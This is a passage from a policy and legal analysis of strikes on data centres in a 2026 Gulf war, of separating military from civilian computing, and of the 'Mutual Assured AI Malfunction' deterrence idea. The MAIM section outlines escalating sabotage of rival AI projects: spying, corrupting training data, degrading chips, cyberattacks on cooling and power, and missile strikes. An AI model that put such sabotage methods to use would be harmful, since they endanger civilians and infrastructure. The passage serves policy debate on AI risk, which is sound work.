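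A system that pays soldiers is closer to military action than an oil terminal is, so Bank Sepah's data centre may well meet the first condition. The military advantage of attacking it is less obvious, because soldiers can fight for weeks without pay and The Jerusalem Post expected the bank to look for other ways of paying them. Geopolitical Monitor suggests that the attackers may have hoped to encourage desertions. This could be a military advantage if many units were likely to lose men, but a general hope of lowering morale does not qualify.

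An apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah's services the day before the missile hit, so the missile may not have caused all of the online banking trouble that followed. If hacking could have stopped the payroll for as long, the attacker should, as a precaution, have chosen it over a missile that endangered the staff and anyone nearby.

#### What it does to American complaints

After this strike, the United States cannot convincingly claim that data centres as a class are off limits. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces had already bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. In a CSIS commentary, Harding mentions that Bank Sepah's data centre was attacked in the war, but does not say who attacked it or ask whether the proposed policy should also restrain American forces.

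Washington could argue more narrowly that Bank Sepah's computers served Iran's armed forces directly, while Amazon's in the Gulf had no such direct military role. That would be consistent with the law, but Washington would also be conceding that an enemy may lawfully attack an American data centre that runs the Pentagon's payroll. It would also have to disclose enough about its use of commercial sites for others to believe the distinction.

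Iran responded within hours by threatening banks and economic centres linked to the United States and Israel, and told people to stay 1,000 metres away from banks. Its list of technology companies' sites appeared the same day. The bank strike gave Iran an argument for more attacks on data centres, but it did not start them, because Iran had attacked Amazon ten days earlier.

### Separating military from civilian computing

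Countries at war must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. Moffet and Travers take this to mean that governments should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, just as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential district. UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether the law requires strict separation.

Klonowska and Schmitt describe three degrees of separation between military and civilian computing. A government can keep military work out of commercial data centres altogether. South Korea has its own defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. A government can also rent from commercial companies but use separate buildings or portable units. If it has to share a building, it can at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking records.

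The United States already separates some of its military computing from civilian computing. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centres in Iowa and Virginia, and Amazon and Oracle have similar arrangements. However, Google told The Intercept that the Pentagon also uses Google's general public cloud, depending on how sensitive the data is.

Fully separating military from civilian computing would be expensive, because a military would have to pay for machines that sit idle between crises instead of renting them when needed. Israel argues that its own data centres cannot match the advanced chips and storage of the big technology companies. Data residency laws also make separation harder. Abuwasel notes that governments that want their data kept at home often require their contractors to do the same, which puts defence suppliers and ordinary businesses in the same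 few buildings.

A military-only site is also easier to identify and plainly lawful to attack. Commanders may prefer to spread their work across many commercial sites so that no single strike can stop it, but each of those sites could then become a target. Small portable data centres on military bases are a better compromise for urgent battlefield work because they keep computing close to the troops and put few civilians at risk.

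Separating military from civilian computing protects civilians only if the enemy knows about the separation and cares about it. SMEX, a digital rights organisation that opposes treating data centres as lawful targets, wants a clear separation between the two uses and more openness from governments and operators. An operator could let an independent inspector confirm that a region has no military customers, without revealing who its civilian customers are. An attacker that wanted to hurt the economy could still strike, but it would lose its best excuse for doing so.

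Separation could also matter for compensation. In 1898, during the Spanish–American War, the US Navy cut telegraph cables owned by a British company. A tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing, partly because the company's contracts obliged it to carry Spanish government messages. Abuwasel concludes that companies are very unlikely to win compensation from states for the 2026 strikes. An operator that could prove it had no military customers would have a better argument than the cable company had, but probably no practical way to make Iran pay.

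### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, challenge the protection of data centres on different grounds. They worry that one country will race to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that rivals' ability to sabotage such a project discourages the race, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

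The argument assumes that other great powers would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether the rival used it to dominate them or lost control of it. It also assumes that they could find and stop the project, and that every government would know this in advance and so would not expect its own project to succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several levels of sabotage. A state might begin by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or slow the chips down, and then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues place missile strikes on data centres near the top, just below wider hostilities, and think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

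Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works mainly by denial, because sabotage takes away what a country racing for AI dominance hoped to gain. Suppose a project costs 100 units, success would be worth 1,000, and the chance of success is 40% if nobody interferes. The project's expected net gain is then 300 units, but if the threat of sabotage cuts the chance of success below 10%, the country should expect a loss.

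| Chance that rivals stop the project | Chance of success | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 300 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 |
| 80% | 8% | −20 |

In this example, the race stops being worthwhile when rivals have more than a 75% chance of stopping it. Better air defences or a deep bunker could lower that chance below 75% and restart the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the largest AI projects to stay vulnerable. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and suggest similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They also doubt that fortification would work. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

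#### Objections and replies

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but argues that it might fail if developers became good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs. A rival government could then threaten them only with missiles, and would have to choose between letting them finish and attacking a nuclear power's territory.

In response, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes preparing more cyberattacks, so that missiles stay a last resort, and agreeing in advance what each level of sabotage means. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, but northern Virginia already has more than 300 a short drive from the Pentagon, according to Balents. Relying on cyberattacks also conflicts with another of the strategy's aims. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard their models closely against theft by terrorists, and many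 of the same safeguards would keep out a rival state's saboteurs.

The other danger is that rivals may no longer be able to stop a project by disabling one campus. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and chips, and ways of spreading training across many sites, will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for progress beyond the current frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this and propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would check a site's code and report only whether it broke the agreed limits. They also expect the standoff to be temporary. But inspections need the inspected country's cooperation, and the threat of sabotage meant to secure that cooperation weakens as training spreads out.

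A rival would also have to decide when to attack. If it acts early, it may start a war over a project that would have failed, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late. Inspections would help here too, but no inspector could say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable. Governments also disagree about how close superintelligence is, and one that thinks it is decades away will not risk a war to prevent it.

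Some readers may take the strategy as a call to bomb data centres. Its defenders can reply that it prefers quieter methods and mostly describes an existing vulnerability. But it also recommends that states improve their ability to sabotage one another and refrain from building some defences.

#### Where it conflicts with protecting data centres

The Gulf strikes support one premise of MAIM, that large data centres are easy to damage, but they are not an example of MAIM in practice. Iran hit commercial cloud sites during a war, and has not said it was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Under MAIM, a state would have no reason to attack a bank's servers, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services so that saboteurs leave those services alone.

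Most protection is therefore compatible with MAIM. Backups for hospitals, warnings for staff and insurance for a cloud region in Bahrain would not help anyone win a race to superintelligence. The conflict is over the few largest training clusters. Air defence and hardening help these sites most, but they could also convince a rival that it must strike before the defences are ready. Harding's declaration would cover these clusters too. If the United States promised decisive force in response to any attack on its leading AI companies, China might conclude that it could not stop an American project later without a war.

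A government that accepted MAIM could leave the largest training clusters out of such a declaration and negotiate limits on them with its rivals, while fully protecting ordinary cloud services. This would be difficult in practice, because the same chips can train a model one month and run one for customers the next. The government would also struggle to tell a company that the state will defend the company's cheaper data centres but not its most valuable one.

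MAIM and the law of armed conflict also expose different data centres to attack. In a war, the law may allow an attack on an ordinary server hall that stores targeting data, even though it has no bearing on the race to superintelligence. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack training clusters in peacetime, which may have no military customers. The United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Without that approval, a government that bombed such a cluster would have to argue that an AI system still in training already amounted to an armed attack, or was about to become one.
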